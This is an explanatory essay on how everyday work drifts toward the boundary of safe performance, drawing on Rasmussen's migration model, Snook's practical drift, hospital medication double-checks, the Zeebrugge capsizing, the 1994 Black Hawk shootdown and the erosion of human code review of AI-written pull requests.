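# Practical drift and migration toward the boundary of safe performance

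## What does it mean for work to drift toward the boundary of safe performance?

In safety research, drift is the slow movement of everyday work away from its written rules and toward the point where accidents begin. The idea comes from studies of disasters at sea, in industry, in military aviation and in spaceflight. Researchers repeatedly found that on the day of the accident, the people involved had done more or less what they did every day. The same worry now applies to people who check AI output, because there is suddenly much more of it to check.

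Four people supplied most of the vocabulary. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who worked for decades on industrial risk, wrote in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that work migrates toward accidents under pressure for lower cost and less effort. Scott Snook, a US Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organizational behaviour, studied the April 1994 shootdown of two American helicopters by two American fighter jets over northern Iraq, which killed all 26 people aboard. In *Friendly Fire*, he used the term practical drift for the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Sidney Dekker, whose doctorate is in how people and machines work together, dealt with accidents in otherwise very safe parts of aerospace in *Why we need new accident models*. His term drift into failure describes an organisation's movement toward an accident through small steps that each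 seemed reasonable. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist at Columbia University, studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Her term normalization of deviance describes how a group comes to accept as normal what it once treated as a warning.

### A second signature

In a hypothetical children's ward, two nurses must check and sign for every intravenous dose. A doctor orders a drug at 5 milligrams per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kilograms, so the child needs 60 milligrams. The vials contain 20 milligrams per millilitre, so the syringe should hold 3 millilitres.

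When the rule is new, the second nurse takes the prescription and the vial, works out the 3 millilitres alone, and only then looks at the syringe. During a busy winter, the first nurse starts mentioning the answer while handing over the chart. The second nurse still does the sum, but already knows the expected answer. A year later she skims her colleague's arithmetic instead of repeating it. A year after that she reads the label, glances at the syringe and signs, so the charts still carry two signatures, as they did when she worked out the dose alone.

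Something like this last stage seems to be common in real hospitals. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, collected medicines policies from English hospital trusts and got usable information from 82. Fifty-two of these required the two checks to be independent, but only 21 explained how to carry out a double-check or why independence matters. They also surveyed medication safety officers, the staff who promote the reporting of medicine errors. Of the 48 who replied, 4% thought that checking always followed the policy; the most common answer was "some of the time". One officer suspected that nurses often ask a colleague to check "this morphine" when they should be asking what the drug is. Halligan and colleagues give a plausible reason: people pay less and less attention to a task they repeat many times in the same setting. These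 opinions suggest a gap between policy and practice, but they were collected only once, so we can't tell from them whether the checks were ever done better.

Suppose the first nurse on the invented ward makes an ordinary mistake. She misreads the vial as 10 milligrams per millilitre and draws up 6 millilitres, twice the right dose. If the second nurse recalculates the dose properly, she will usually catch the error, and it gets through only if she slips too. If she only glances at it, the first nurse's misreading can be enough to harm the child. The boundary of safe performance lies somewhere between these two ways of working. It is the limit beyond which normal variation in the work can cause an irreversible accident. The margin is the distance between how people now work and that boundary. Irreversibility matters here, as it did for Rasmussen, because an error noticed while the syringe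 is still on the tray can be corrected, whereas after the injection it has become an accident.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much a glance can reduce the margin of safety, and how hard the loss is to notice. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists experiments in which researchers planted known errors to see how many the checkers would catch. In one, an independent double check caught 95%. In another, a simulation, second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors when their checklist did not prompt them to verify the patient's identity, and 80% when it did. The experiments involved different tasks, so the 95% and the 15% serve here only as plausible ends of a range. Suppose the first nurses on a ward make a total of one dangerous slip a year. If the second check catches 95% of such slips, one gets through about every 20 years. If it catches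 15%, one gets through about every 14 months. If slips occur at random, the ward still has a 43% chance of getting through any given year without a missed slip at the lower catch rate, so a nurse who judged the new habit by last year's results could easily conclude that it was fine.

The figures also suggest why nobody can mark exactly where the boundary lies. Risk rises gradually, and accidents are too rare for people to judge from them how much risk they are taking. The online overview *Rasmussen and practical drift* describes the boundary as fuzzy for this reason, and adds that it can move. If the pharmacy switches to vials of 40 milligrams per millilitre, the familiar 3 millilitres becomes a double dose, and the nurses have less margin even though they are working exactly as they did last week.

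Hospitals use defence in depth, which means protection by several independent barriers, so that the failure of one causes no visible harm. Suppose the ward also has an infusion pump with a dose limit that stops nine in ten of the errors that get past the nurses. A dangerous dose then reaches a child about once in 200 years if the second check is careful, and about once in 12 years if it is only a glance. Reducing the check to a glance removes most of its value, but in all likelihood no dangerous dose will reach a child for a long time.

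Overlapping defences are good design, but Rasmussen observed that a breach of one "has no immediate, visible effect", so people may not notice it while they work. He also concluded that how far one person can safely go depends on what other people have done to the other defences. Suppose a technician, tired of false alarms, switches off the pump's limit, reasoning that two nurses check every dose anyway. The nurses, however, have been relying on the pump. Dangerous doses are back to one every 14 months, and neither the technician nor the nurses can see the whole change.

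### Coverage, depth and the rule for rejection

The claim that a check "got worse" is too vague to measure. A checking standard has three parts: coverage (the share of the work people check), depth (how closely they look), and the rule for rejection (what leads them to send something back). The standard that counts is the one people apply in practice, even if the written one differs.

Checks on the ward can lose coverage as well as depth. On a short-staffed night, the second nurse signs a stack of charts at the end of the shift, including charts for doses she never saw. In the systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, the reported share of administrations that followed the double-checking requirement ranged from 52% to 97%.

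Drift in the rule for rejecting a dose is easier to overlook. At first the nurses send the syringe back whenever their two calculations disagree. Then they accept 3.1 millilitres as rounding, and later 3.3. After that they let through an order with no recorded weight, because everybody knows the child. Both nurses may still be recalculating every dose with full attention, but they no longer act on every problem they find.

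The one-line rule stays the same throughout, and an auditor who counts signatures will find perfect compliance. Small losses also multiply. Suppose the nurses skip the check on one dose in ten, miss one in ten of the errors in the doses they do check, and let through one in ten of the errors they spot. Each rate looks respectable by itself, but together they mean that the nurses stop only about 73% of errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

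### What counts as drift

A gap between rules and practice does not by itself show that work is drifting toward the boundary of safe performance. Rasmussen thought that workers practically never follow instructions to the letter, because the people who write them cannot foresee every local circumstance. He noted that civil servants can strike by working according to the rules. "Drift" must therefore mean something narrower than deviation from the rules, or it will apply to every workplace.

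An exhausted nurse who signs without looking on Tuesday but recalculates as usual on Wednesday has had a lapse. The lapse may kill someone, but the ward's normal way of working has not changed.

A charge nurse might also suspend the second signature until midnight because a bus crash has filled the emergency department. She is knowingly taking a risk for a limited time, having weighed the loss of the check against the needs of children waiting for treatment. This can turn into drift if nobody restores the check at midnight, and staff then skip it on the next busy night and eventually on ordinary ones.

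Drift is hardest to distinguish from a rule change that people make openly because of evidence, and double-checking is a good example. Of the three good-quality studies in the systematic review, only one found a significant association between double-checking and fewer errors. In a randomised simulation trial, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), independent double-checks improved error detection among experienced nurses but not among nurses early in their careers, and took about five minutes longer per set of medicines. In Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, researchers ask whether it is time to end mandatory double-checking. A hospital that dropped the second signature for most medicines because of this work, told everyone, and tracked errors afterwards would have moved further from the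 old practice than the invented ward did, and much faster. The change might be a mistake, but somebody would have decided on all of it and checked its effect on safety.

Drift, then, requires four things at once:

1. Practice has changed. This takes observations from at least two dates, which a single survey cannot supply.
2. The change is gradual. No one step stands out enough to make people stop and reconsider.
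3. Nobody decided on the total change. People may well have chosen individual steps. *Rasmussen and practical drift* separates drift from deliberate incrementalism, in which someone picks the end state in advance and gets there in pieces small enough to avoid opposition.
4. The margin has shrunk.

The fourth condition does not follow from the other three, and it is usually the hardest to establish. Pruchnicki and Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, write of a "gradual shift in norms and erosion of safety margins", but norms can shift without eroding safety margins. If the second nurse rarely caught anything, replacing her full check with a glance adds little risk for the children and saves a great deal of time. (Halligan and colleagues cite an Australian estimate that double-checking took 133 nurse-hours a day in one 340-bed children's hospital.) Or the first nurse may have become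 more accurate, say because the pharmacy now supplies syringes prefilled with the right dose, so fewer errors reach the patient even though the second check is less thorough. Evidence that people check less supports the first condition. Showing that the work has become less safe requires other evidence, such as a count of the errors that get past both nurses or a test with seeded errors.

### How programmers check each other's work

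The best data on how people check AI output come from software, where checking leaves a dated record. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which others can review before merging it into the main code. Its author may be a person, a person using an AI tool, or an AI agent that writes and submits code with little help.

GitHub's *Pull request reviews* defines three options for reviewers on GitHub, a widely used platform for code review. They can comment, which gives feedback without ruling on the change; approve, which declares it ready to merge; or request changes, which flags problems the author should address first. Reviewers can also comment on particular lines. A project may require a specific number of approvals before a merge, as GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains. This requirement has the same weakness as the ward's two signatures, because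 an approval counts the same however much the reviewer read. If a merged change turns out badly, someone can revert it. GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* describes this as a new pull request that undoes the old one, so the reversal is also recorded.

Researchers can turn these records into rough measures of a checking standard. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures coverage as the share of pull requests formally reviewed by at least one human other than the author. To measure depth, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, separate substantive reviews, which include a human-written comment, from silent approvals, which do not. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, count the comments on particular lines and the words in them. They also track how often reviewers request changes, which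 is the closest measure of a rule for rejection. Reverts give a partial count of escapes.

Such data are attractive mostly for their length and detail. He and colleagues had 196,212 pull requests from one company over 28 months, and Yu and colleagues could compare earlier and later reviews by the same 400 people. The first two conditions require this length and detail, which the survey of English hospitals lacks.

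However, these measures are crude. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cautions that counts of reviews and comments may not reflect how deep a review went, how difficult the change was, or what people discussed off the platform. One reviewer may read a change carefully for an hour and approve it without comment, while another comments only on a misspelt variable name. Reverts capture only the problems that programmers notice.

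## Why does everyday work move toward the boundary?

On the invented ward, the second check shrank over a few years from a full recalculation to a glance, although none of the nurses set out to make it worse. People vary how they work all the time. Rasmussen's 1997 model is an attempt to explain why these changes tend to add up in one direction, instead of careful and careless habits roughly balancing out.

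### Three boundaries and two pressures

Rasmussen starts from the freedom every job leaves the worker. Under the ward's rule, two nurses must check and sign, but they can choose when the second nurse comes over, whether she has already heard the answer, and how long she looks. Workers settle such questions by trying things out, guided by workload, cost, the risk of failure, and what Rasmussen calls the "joy of exploration".

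Rasmussen draws the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The organisation can't afford to go on past the boundary of economic failure, and the staff can't keep up past the boundary of unacceptable workload. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, his name for the boundary of safe performance. A ward where three nurses recalculated every dose would probably be very safe, but it would also be expensive and exhausting to run.

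Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from economic failure. Rasmussen calls this the cost gradient, meaning a slope on which each small step saves something. Workers also discover an effort gradient as they keep finding easier ways to do the same job. Work that moves away from both economic failure and exhaustion is probably moving toward the boundary of safe performance. This can happen without greed or laziness. A nurse who saves four minutes on a check can use them to comfort a child in pain, and a manager who cuts a night shift may be keeping the ward open.

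Everyday work also varies a good deal at random. A colleague is off sick, the pharmacy changes a label, or somebody tries doing things in a different order. Rasmussen compares these small local changes to the "Brownian movements" of gas molecules. On their own they would lead nowhere in particular, but people are more likely to keep the changes that save time or money, so the work migrates.

Safety campaigns can create a push away from the boundary, which Rasmussen calls a counter-gradient. His diagram also separates the real boundary from the perceived one, where people believe danger begins, and labels the gap between them the error margin. People who are too optimistic about where danger begins can cross the real boundary while feeling safe.

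People can easily be too optimistic about the boundary of safe performance, because they learn much less about it than about the other two. The overtime bill arrives every month and the nurses' feet hurt every night. But Cook and Rasmussen point out in *Going solid* (2005) that only an accident shows unambiguously where the safety boundary lies. Marcus and Nichols argue in *On the edge* (1999) that organisations neglect apparent warnings partly because their resources are limited and partly because of how they allocate them. The cost pressure that moves work toward the boundary may therefore also make people less likely to notice the movement.

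Rasmussen's evidence comes largely from disasters, and he cites court reports on the explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant, the gas leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl reactor accident and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. He argues that in each case the organisation had migrated toward the accident under competitive pressure to cut costs, and that none of the accidents came from a chance coincidence of independent failures. Four well-known disasters are a small and unrepresentative sample, however, and critics object that someone looking back could tell this story about any accident.

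### The Zeebrugge map

In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen mapped the decisions that led to the accident rather than asking only who should have shut the doors. People had made those decisions at different times and in different places, each trying to keep costs down in their own part of the business.

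The map covers vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, traffic scheduling and the running of the ship. The ship was less stable because a shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies' routines led to excess loads, and the ferry carried too many passengers. The company had also transferred the Herald to Zeebrugge, where the crew had to dock differently because the berth was unlike the one at Calais. The map also includes time pressure, the standing orders and the captain's planning, and it ends with the crew relying on unsafe rules of thumb. Rasmussen notes that an analyst can easily pick out such combinations after an accident, but that people in separate departments very likely can't while they are busy with their daily decisions.

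One defence on a ferry can hide the loss of another, as with the ward's double-check and infusion pump. A slightly overloaded ferry arrives safely as long as the crew shut the doors, and a crew that is slow to shut them may go years without an accident if the ship is stable and the sea is calm.

Rasmussen therefore expects defences to degenerate systematically wherever cost pressure dominates. An ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour can then trigger an accident that was, in a phrase he takes from accident investigations, "waiting for its release". He adds that if an extra safety measure had removed that trigger, another would very likely have set off the accident later.

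That last claim seems too strong as a general rule. If a device had prevented the Herald from sailing with its doors open, the overloading and time pressure would have remained, but a different accident might have taken decades to happen, or never happened. Rasmussen's reasoning is a good argument against stopping at the trigger, but a weaker one against removing triggers, especially when they are few and easy to remove.

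### A random walk toward an accident

Rasmussen's comparison with Brownian movement is only an analogy, and his paper contains no equations for it. The following mathematical illustration is not from his paper, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a workplace starts with a margin of 100 units. Pressure to reduce cost and effort removes an average of 1 unit a week. Random variation also changes the margin, with a standard deviation of 5 units a week, so the margin often grows or shrinks by several units for no lasting reason. The work reaches the boundary when the margin first hits zero.

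If we treat the movement as continuous, the time this takes has a known distribution (the inverse Gaussian), with a simple mean and standard deviation:

- Mean time = margin ÷ average weekly loss = 100 ÷ 1 = 100 weeks.
- Standard deviation = √(margin × noise² ÷ loss³) = √(100 × 25 ÷ 1) = 50 weeks.

The time to reach the boundary varies widely, with a standard deviation of 50 weeks around a mean of 100. If many identical workplaces started to drift on the same day under the same pressure, about one in eight would reach the boundary within a year, and about one in eight would still not have reached it after three years. So we can infer little from the date of an accident about when the drift began. An investigator who looks only at the preceding months may find a bad week and miss a loss of margin that began years earlier.

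The loss is also hard to notice from the inside, because the margin grows in 42% of weeks even though it shrinks over the long run. A manager who compares the margin at the start and end of a four-week period will find an improvement about a third of the time, even if she can measure it exactly. On a real ward, she would have to guess it from signatures and the absence of accidents.

The example is much simpler than real work. The boundary and the pressure never change, and nobody becomes more careful after a scare. Real people react both to scares and to long periods without them.

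### When the safety limit moves too

Cook and Rasmussen add another line, the marginal boundary, to the diagram. It lies inside the real boundary of safe performance and marks the limit of what the organisation treats as acceptable. Crossing it on purpose violates the organisation's norms. If people cross it by accident and notice, they call the episode a near miss and quickly move back inside the line.

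People can also move this line. After a painful and well-publicised accident, they usually move it sharply inwards. During a long quiet period it moves gradually outwards, because somebody goes past it, nothing bad happens, and the next person has less reason to stop there. Cook and Rasmussen call this "flirting with the margin". Brooker (2014), writing for software engineers, quotes a talk in which Cook explained that, after repeated success, people are tempted to think that the margin is too conservative and that they could use the space.

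This creates a feedback loop, which Morrison and Wears simulated in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* using system dynamics, a method for calculating how feedback loops behave over time. They simplified the diagram considerably, merging workload and efficiency into a single boundary and placing everything on one vertical scale, with safer work higher up, according to Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022), who extended the simulation in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*.

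In this simulation, efficiency pressure pushes the work down and safety pressure pushes it up. Safety pressure weakens as the work gets further from the marginal boundary. If the work dips below that boundary without an accident, people accept the new position and lower the boundary. The work is then further above the boundary than it would otherwise have been, so safety pressure falls and the work can sink again. Expectations about efficiency also adapt. Once the organisation has run more cheaply without an accident, the lower cost becomes normal and the pressure for further savings grows.

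Morrison and Wears found that their simulations reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen had described, including operation at very high risk of a catastrophic failure. This is a useful check on the theory's logic, because a verbal theory can contain gaps that only become obvious when someone writes out every step. But they built the pressures and the movable limits into the simulations, so the result doesn't show whether real organisations work this way, or how often.

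Nizar and colleagues thought that treating workload and efficiency as one pressure missed something important about ships. Some companies save money by sailing without a third mate, which leaves the remaining officers with more work and less rest. The officers then look for shortcuts, and seafarers commonly hide some of what happens on board from staff on shore. In their version, efficiency pressure also raises the crew's workload, which makes the crew more eager to save effort. A manager who cuts the crew may think only about the cost and not account for the crew's shortcuts, which move work even closer to the boundary.

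### Going solid

Work can move toward the boundary slowly, but Cook and Rasmussen describe how it can also start to move in sudden jumps. Their term "going solid" is slang from nuclear power. A steam boiler is manageable as long as it contains both steam and liquid water. When it fills completely with liquid, it suddenly behaves very differently and becomes hard to control. They argue that a hospital changes in a similar way when every unit is full.

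In normal times, a hospital has some slack. If intensive care is full, staff can keep a new patient in the recovery room or the emergency department for a while. One unit's bad day then stays mostly in that unit. A full hospital has lost this buffer, as a case from a large American hospital shows:

1. Patient A's operation was nearly over, but the recovery room had no free place.
2. Patient B was in the recovery room only because there was no free bed in intensive care.
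3. Patient C had an intensive care bed but was well enough for an ordinary ward, where there was no free bed either.
4. Patient D had a ward bed, was ready to go home, and was waiting for a relative to collect him.

Patient A was stuck in an operating room because patient D's lift home hadn't arrived. The hospital stayed full, or "solid", for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators matched each expected discharge with an expected end of surgery, and senior managers helped make moment-to-moment decisions about beds.

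In another case, a team anaesthetised a patient before the necessary intensive care bed was free, which had become routine. The patient due to leave that bed then got worse, and the team had to call off the operation with their own patient already asleep. Presumably, teams had once normally waited for an empty bed, and each successful early start made the next one look more reasonable.

Going solid also gives staff reasons to hide resources from one another. They can exaggerate how sick their patients are to get more nurses, or claim that an empty bed is still being cleaned. A doctor can keep a patient who is ready for the ward in intensive care to save the bed for the next patient who needs surgery. Each trick helps one unit but prolongs the shortage for everyone. Managers may be reluctant to restore the slack because a full hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients.

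Cook and Rasmussen represent going solid as a sudden increase in the size of the movements. In the random walk, if the margin stays at 100 and the average loss at 1 a week, tripling the weekly noise from 5 to 15 raises the chance of reaching the boundary within the first 26 weeks from about 0.3% to about 29%. The mean time to the boundary is still 100 weeks, because some workplaces get lucky and last much longer. A hospital can therefore become far more dangerous in the short run even if its average practice is sliding no faster than before. Cook and Rasmussen think that some organisations work fairly close to the boundary and remain safe by keeping their movements small, and that such organisations are often in heavily regulated industries such as commercial aviation and nuclear power.

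This account of how a full hospital works is persuasive, but its evidence consists of cases. Cook and Rasmussen acknowledged that the area had few research results and called for ways to measure the effects. A heavier workload may also make people check less carefully, but patient A would have been stuck even if everyone had checked perfectly.

### Why not just add more margin?

One response to drift is to start further from the boundary. In the random walk, doubling the margin to 200 doubles the mean time to reach the boundary, to 200 weeks, if the average loss stays at 1 a week. Rasmussen doubted that it would, because he expected people to adapt to a wider margin by using it up. He cites traffic studies that reported this kind of compensation after anti-lock brakes and separate cycle paths were introduced, and the observation that drivers speed up when the road becomes too undemanding.

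If people do use up the extra margin, safety depends on how easily they can recover near the boundary. A redesign that widens the margin but makes the loss of control more abrupt could then leave them worse off. Cook and Rasmussen raised a similar worry about hospital software. It might move the boundary of safe performance outwards, but people might use up the gain by working closer to it, and the software would also tie the hospital's units more tightly together.

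The traffic studies suggest that compensation can happen, but not that it always cancels the whole benefit. Driving is also a special case. Rasmussen thought that drivers respond to how the car handles rather than to an abstract level of risk. A driver can feel the tyres begin to slip, but a nurse gets no such signal when her check becomes less thorough. She may be slower to take advantage of a safer system because she can't feel that it is safer, but she also gets no warning when she has used up the benefit.

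Rasmussen accepted that safety campaigns had helped industry reach a high level of safety, but he argued that a campaign works only while it counteracts the pressures of cost and effort, so campaigning can never stop. In the random walk, a campaign that halves the average loss would double the mean time to the boundary if it continued forever. If it stops after three months, the old rate of loss returns.

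Campaigns can also backfire. In *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?*, Hall and Madsen (2022) found that roadside signs showing the number of traffic deaths increased crashes. The effect was larger when the number was higher and the road more complex, and it was strongest close to the signs. This pattern is consistent with the signs distracting drivers when they needed to focus on the road. The finding is a good reason to test a campaign before expanding it, but it has little bearing on Rasmussen's claim that a campaign's benefits last only as long as the pressure does.

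### Making the boundary visible

Rasmussen's preferred remedy was to identify the boundary explicitly, make it visible to the people doing the work, and let them learn to cope near it. He argued that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a very large margin, because people under pressure will erode such a margin unpredictably. It may also be more efficient, which matters if cost pressure causes the drift.

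Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, treat keeping work safe as a feedback control problem, like keeping a room at a set temperature. An organisation needs an explicit safety target, a measurement of how safe the work is now, and a way to respond to the difference. Measurement is the hard part, and Rasmussen (1997) wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

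On the invented ward, counting signatures would be a very poor way to measure how close the nurses are to the boundary. A trainer could instead plant errors among practice syringes and gradually shorten the time allowed for each check. The nurses would learn how fast they can go before they start to miss errors, without putting any child at risk. If the ward repeated the exercise every few months, it would also learn whether the share of errors caught was falling. The exercise would still give only a partial view of the boundary, because nurses who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully than they do on a real shift at four in the morning.

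Rasmussen called his remedy the most promising general approach but didn't report a trial of it. He also acknowledged that it suits some work better than others. Engineers can often calculate the conditions for safe operation of a power station or chemical plant, but he wrote that finding the boundaries of less structured work was still a research problem.

Nizar and colleagues' simulation gives the idea some theoretical support. They compared managers who could see only part of what the crew were doing with managers who saw all of it and used that information to decide how hard to push for safety and efficiency. Over 15 simulated years, the better-informed managers had an average of 7.8 accidents, about 41% fewer than the 13.1 for the other managers. But their accident rate still rose from 0.26 a year in the one-year simulations to 0.52 a year in the 15-year ones, so seeing the crew's shortcuts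 reduced accidents without stopping the drift. The simulation used no data from real ships, and its units are arbitrary, so the 41% is not an estimate of what a shipping company could expect.

Software engineers have recently begun trying to make the diagram measurable. In *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, Krasnovsky (2026) notes that the diagram specifies no variables, no units of movement and no measurable boundaries. Krasnovsky's test case is the retry, in which a program whose call to another program fails tries the call again. Retries often help, and in the recorded runs 667 calls succeeded on their third attempt. But every retry adds work, so operators limit how many are allowed.

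In two of the runs, retries made up 16.67% of all attempts to read a catalogue, well below a limit of 50%. The share had just fallen to that level in one run and had just risen to it in the other, so judging whether work is approaching a boundary requires its history as well as its present position. Krasnovsky then recalculated the second run with a limit of 20%. The margin shrank from about 33 percentage points to about 3, although the software's behaviour was the same. It is important to distinguish changes in the limit from changes in the work, because a stricter limit can otherwise be mistaken for worse work.

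These limits are only the ones somebody chose to declare. Krasnovsky has not yet shown that the service fails when retries exceed them, or that engineers make better decisions when they can see the movement. An earlier system, DriftGuard-SLA, led to earlier interventions, but the evidence that it shortened the time spent violating the limits was inconclusive.

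## How does local practice come apart from written procedure?

Every group in an organisation feels pressure to save money and effort, but each finds its own ways to do so. Snook's theory of practical drift explains how these differences can kill people when the groups depend on one another. He based the theory on a single accident on 14 April 1994, when Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two Army Black Hawk helicopters.

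### The shootdown

After the Gulf War, the United States and its allies kept Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq to protect the Kurds there. Fighters patrolled this no-fly zone, while Army helicopters carried people and supplies into it. An AWACS radar aircraft circled nearby over Turkey, and its crew had to track friendly aircraft and identify unknown ones. The operation had logged over 50,000 flight hours without a major accident, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), in which the US General Accounting Office reviewed the Air Force's investigation for Congress.

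That morning two Black Hawks flew into the zone carrying allied officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. About an hour later, two F-15s arrived to search the zone for hostile aircraft. The F-15 pilots did not know the helicopters were there. The daily flight order listed flying times for other aircraft but only "as required" for the helicopters, because their plans were so uncertain. The helicopters were also on a different radio frequency, so their crews could not hear the fighter pilots talking to the AWACS.

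Friendly aircraft carry a transponder, which answers a radio query with a code. The operation used one code outside the no-fly zone and another inside it, and the Black Hawks were still sending the outside code. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they did this routinely and that nobody had told them it was wrong.

The lead F-15 pilot found slow-moving contacts on his radar, and the fighters reported them to the AWACS twice. The controllers knew that the helicopters had set off into the zone, and their equipment picked up friendly signals from the helicopters for several minutes, but nobody warned the fighters.

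Each pilot made a single pass to look at the helicopters. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds and his wingman for two or three, at speeds and distances that made them unlikely to see the helicopters' markings. The Black Hawks were carrying extra fuel tanks, which made them look more like Hinds, the armed helicopters that Iraq flew. The lead pilot took them for Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman had seen two helicopters without recognising the type, but he didn't say so. Each pilot fired one missile, killing everyone on board the helicopters.

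An official who knew the investigation well put the number of separate mistakes at more than 130. At least one of them, the helicopters' use of the wrong code, was a real gap between procedure and practice but may have played no part in the deaths. The president of the accident board thought the wrong code was why the F-15s got no reply to one type of query. But GAO agreed with a later Air Force analysis that two of the lead pilot's queries, as he described them, should have produced a reply regardless of the code, and nobody has established why they didn't.

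### From a careful design to a failure

Snook's theory has two dimensions. The first is what guides people's actions. In rule-based action, people follow the written procedure, and in task-based action they do whatever the job seems to need. The second is coupling, which is how much units depend on each other at a given moment. Units are tightly coupled when one unit's mistake quickly disrupts another's work, and loosely coupled when each can work independently.

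Together the dimensions produce four states, as Bisbey (2014) explains in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*:

| State | What guides action | Coupling | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Written rules | Tight | Stable: the rules suit the emergency that the designers have in mind |
| Rules in daily use | Written rules | Loose | Unstable: the rules demand more coordination than an ordinary day needs |
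| Local adaptation | The task at hand | Loose | Stable: the shortcuts suit ordinary days |
| Failure | The task at hand | Tight | Unstable: the units need each other, but their habits no longer fit together |

Local adaptation is stable only in the sense that nothing is pushing people to change what they do, and danger builds up while it lasts.

People who write procedures for dangerous work plan for the worst day, when every unit depends on the others. They also don't want to be blamed for leaving something out, so they write a lot of rules. The worst day rarely comes, and workers notice that many of the steps make no difference. They have to choose between following the whole procedure and getting the job done, so they drop the steps that seem pointless. Each day without trouble strengthens the new habit. Eventually something unusual happens and the units need each other, but none of them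 is working the way the others expect.

The AWACS crews' handling of helicopters seems to fit this pattern. A route controller handled aircraft travelling to and from the no-fly zone, and was supposed to hand each one over at the border to a zone controller, who handled aircraft inside it. Helicopters usually stayed near the border and soon left the zone. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, think crews probably came to see two handovers per trip as wasted effort, and so left helicopters with the route controller. This worked until 14 April, when the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone. The zone controller, who was talking to the F-15s, did not know they were there.

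According to the theory, each unit knows its own shortcuts but sees little of the other units' daily work, so it assumes that they still follow the written procedure. Its own shortcuts then seem safe because the procedure contains many other safeguards. The F-15 pilots believed that the zone contained no friendly helicopters because almost everyone involved had told them so. An officer aboard the AWACS, who represented the commander and had the authority to stop an attack, expected the pilots to ask him for guidance about a possibly hostile aircraft, as the rules required. He later testified that he had no idea they would react so quickly.

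Snook concludes that everyone behaved much as theory would predict, and calls the shootdown "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization". "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for an accident that results from how a system is built and is therefore bound to happen eventually.

Organisations tend to add rules after a failure. According to Bisbey, this restarts the drift with an even wider gap between procedure and everyday work. Three reviews after the shootdown made roughly 350 recommendations in total. Some changes, such as new radios for the helicopters and white stripes on their rotor blades, would be hard to drift away from. But commanders also required a spoken confirmation that each aircraft's transponder was working before it entered the zone, a step that will also seem pointless on most days.

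The evidence for the theory is thin. Snook derived it from the accident it explains, and Bisbey found that researchers had hardly studied practical drift directly and had learned what they knew by looking back at accidents.

### When everyone is responsible

One of Snook's headings for the AWACS crew's part in the accident is "When Everyone's Responsible No One Is". The plane carried a mission crew of about 19, according to Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*. The accident board identified four crew members who had access to signals from friendly aircraft near the F-15s' contacts, and found no evidence that any of them had noticed them.

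Afterwards, the crew disagreed about who should have identified the helicopters. The surveillance staff said they were responsible for the area south of the no-fly zone and the controllers for the zone itself. The controllers said surveillance was responsible for unknown aircraft everywhere. Both groups had reason to shift the blame, because some of the crew faced a possible court martial. But if they were sincere, each group had been relying on the other to identify unknown aircraft in the zone.

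To guard against gaps between training and practice, experienced staff flew with every new AWACS crew on its first mission and explained how people really did things in the no-fly zone. The shootdown happened on this crew's first day. Leveson and colleagues report that one of these advisers was taking a break in the galley and the other was napping. The advisers may have thought a full crew could manage without them, while the crew may have expected the advisers to speak up if anything was wrong.

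The two pilots show the same problem on a smaller scale. When the lead pilot asked for confirmation, the wingman answered "tally two". The wingman later testified that he meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took the answer as agreement. The second check added no information about the helicopters' identity, but it probably made the lead pilot more confident.

A checker can make less effort because she expects a colleague to catch what she misses, or she can treat the colleague's approval as evidence that the work is fine, even if the colleague barely looked. She may do either without realising it.

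This makes extra checkers less valuable than they appear. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that the most effective safety measures remove hazards, or make them much less likely, without relying on redundancy (several safeguards for the same job). One of its examples is colour-coding wires and giving them matching connectors so that technicians make fewer mistakes. But plenty of work has no equivalent, and there a second checker may still be worth having.

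### Two reviewers in a row

In a hypothetical company, two people must review every change to the payment software, first Priya and then Tom. About one change a year contains an error that would send customers' money to strangers, with no way of getting it back. A full review takes an hour and catches 90% of such errors, while a quick look takes ten minutes and catches 50%.

If both reviewers do full reviews and miss errors independently, 1% of the dangerous errors get past them (0.1 × 0.1), or one every hundred years. But almost all changes are harmless, so the reviewers spend almost all of those hours finding nothing important. Priya is busy, and she reasons that Tom will do a full review anyway. If she takes a quick look and he does a full review, 5% of the errors get through (0.5 × 0.1), or one every 20 years. She could reasonably argue that saving 50 minutes on every change justifies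 the extra risk.

Tom, in another office, makes the same calculation about Priya. Now 25% of the errors get through (0.5 × 0.5), or one every four years. Each of them accepted a risk five times higher, but together they have made it 25 times higher. It could be worse if they skim the same familiar parts and skip the same awkward file. In the extreme case, Tom catches nothing that Priya missed, and an error gets through every two years.

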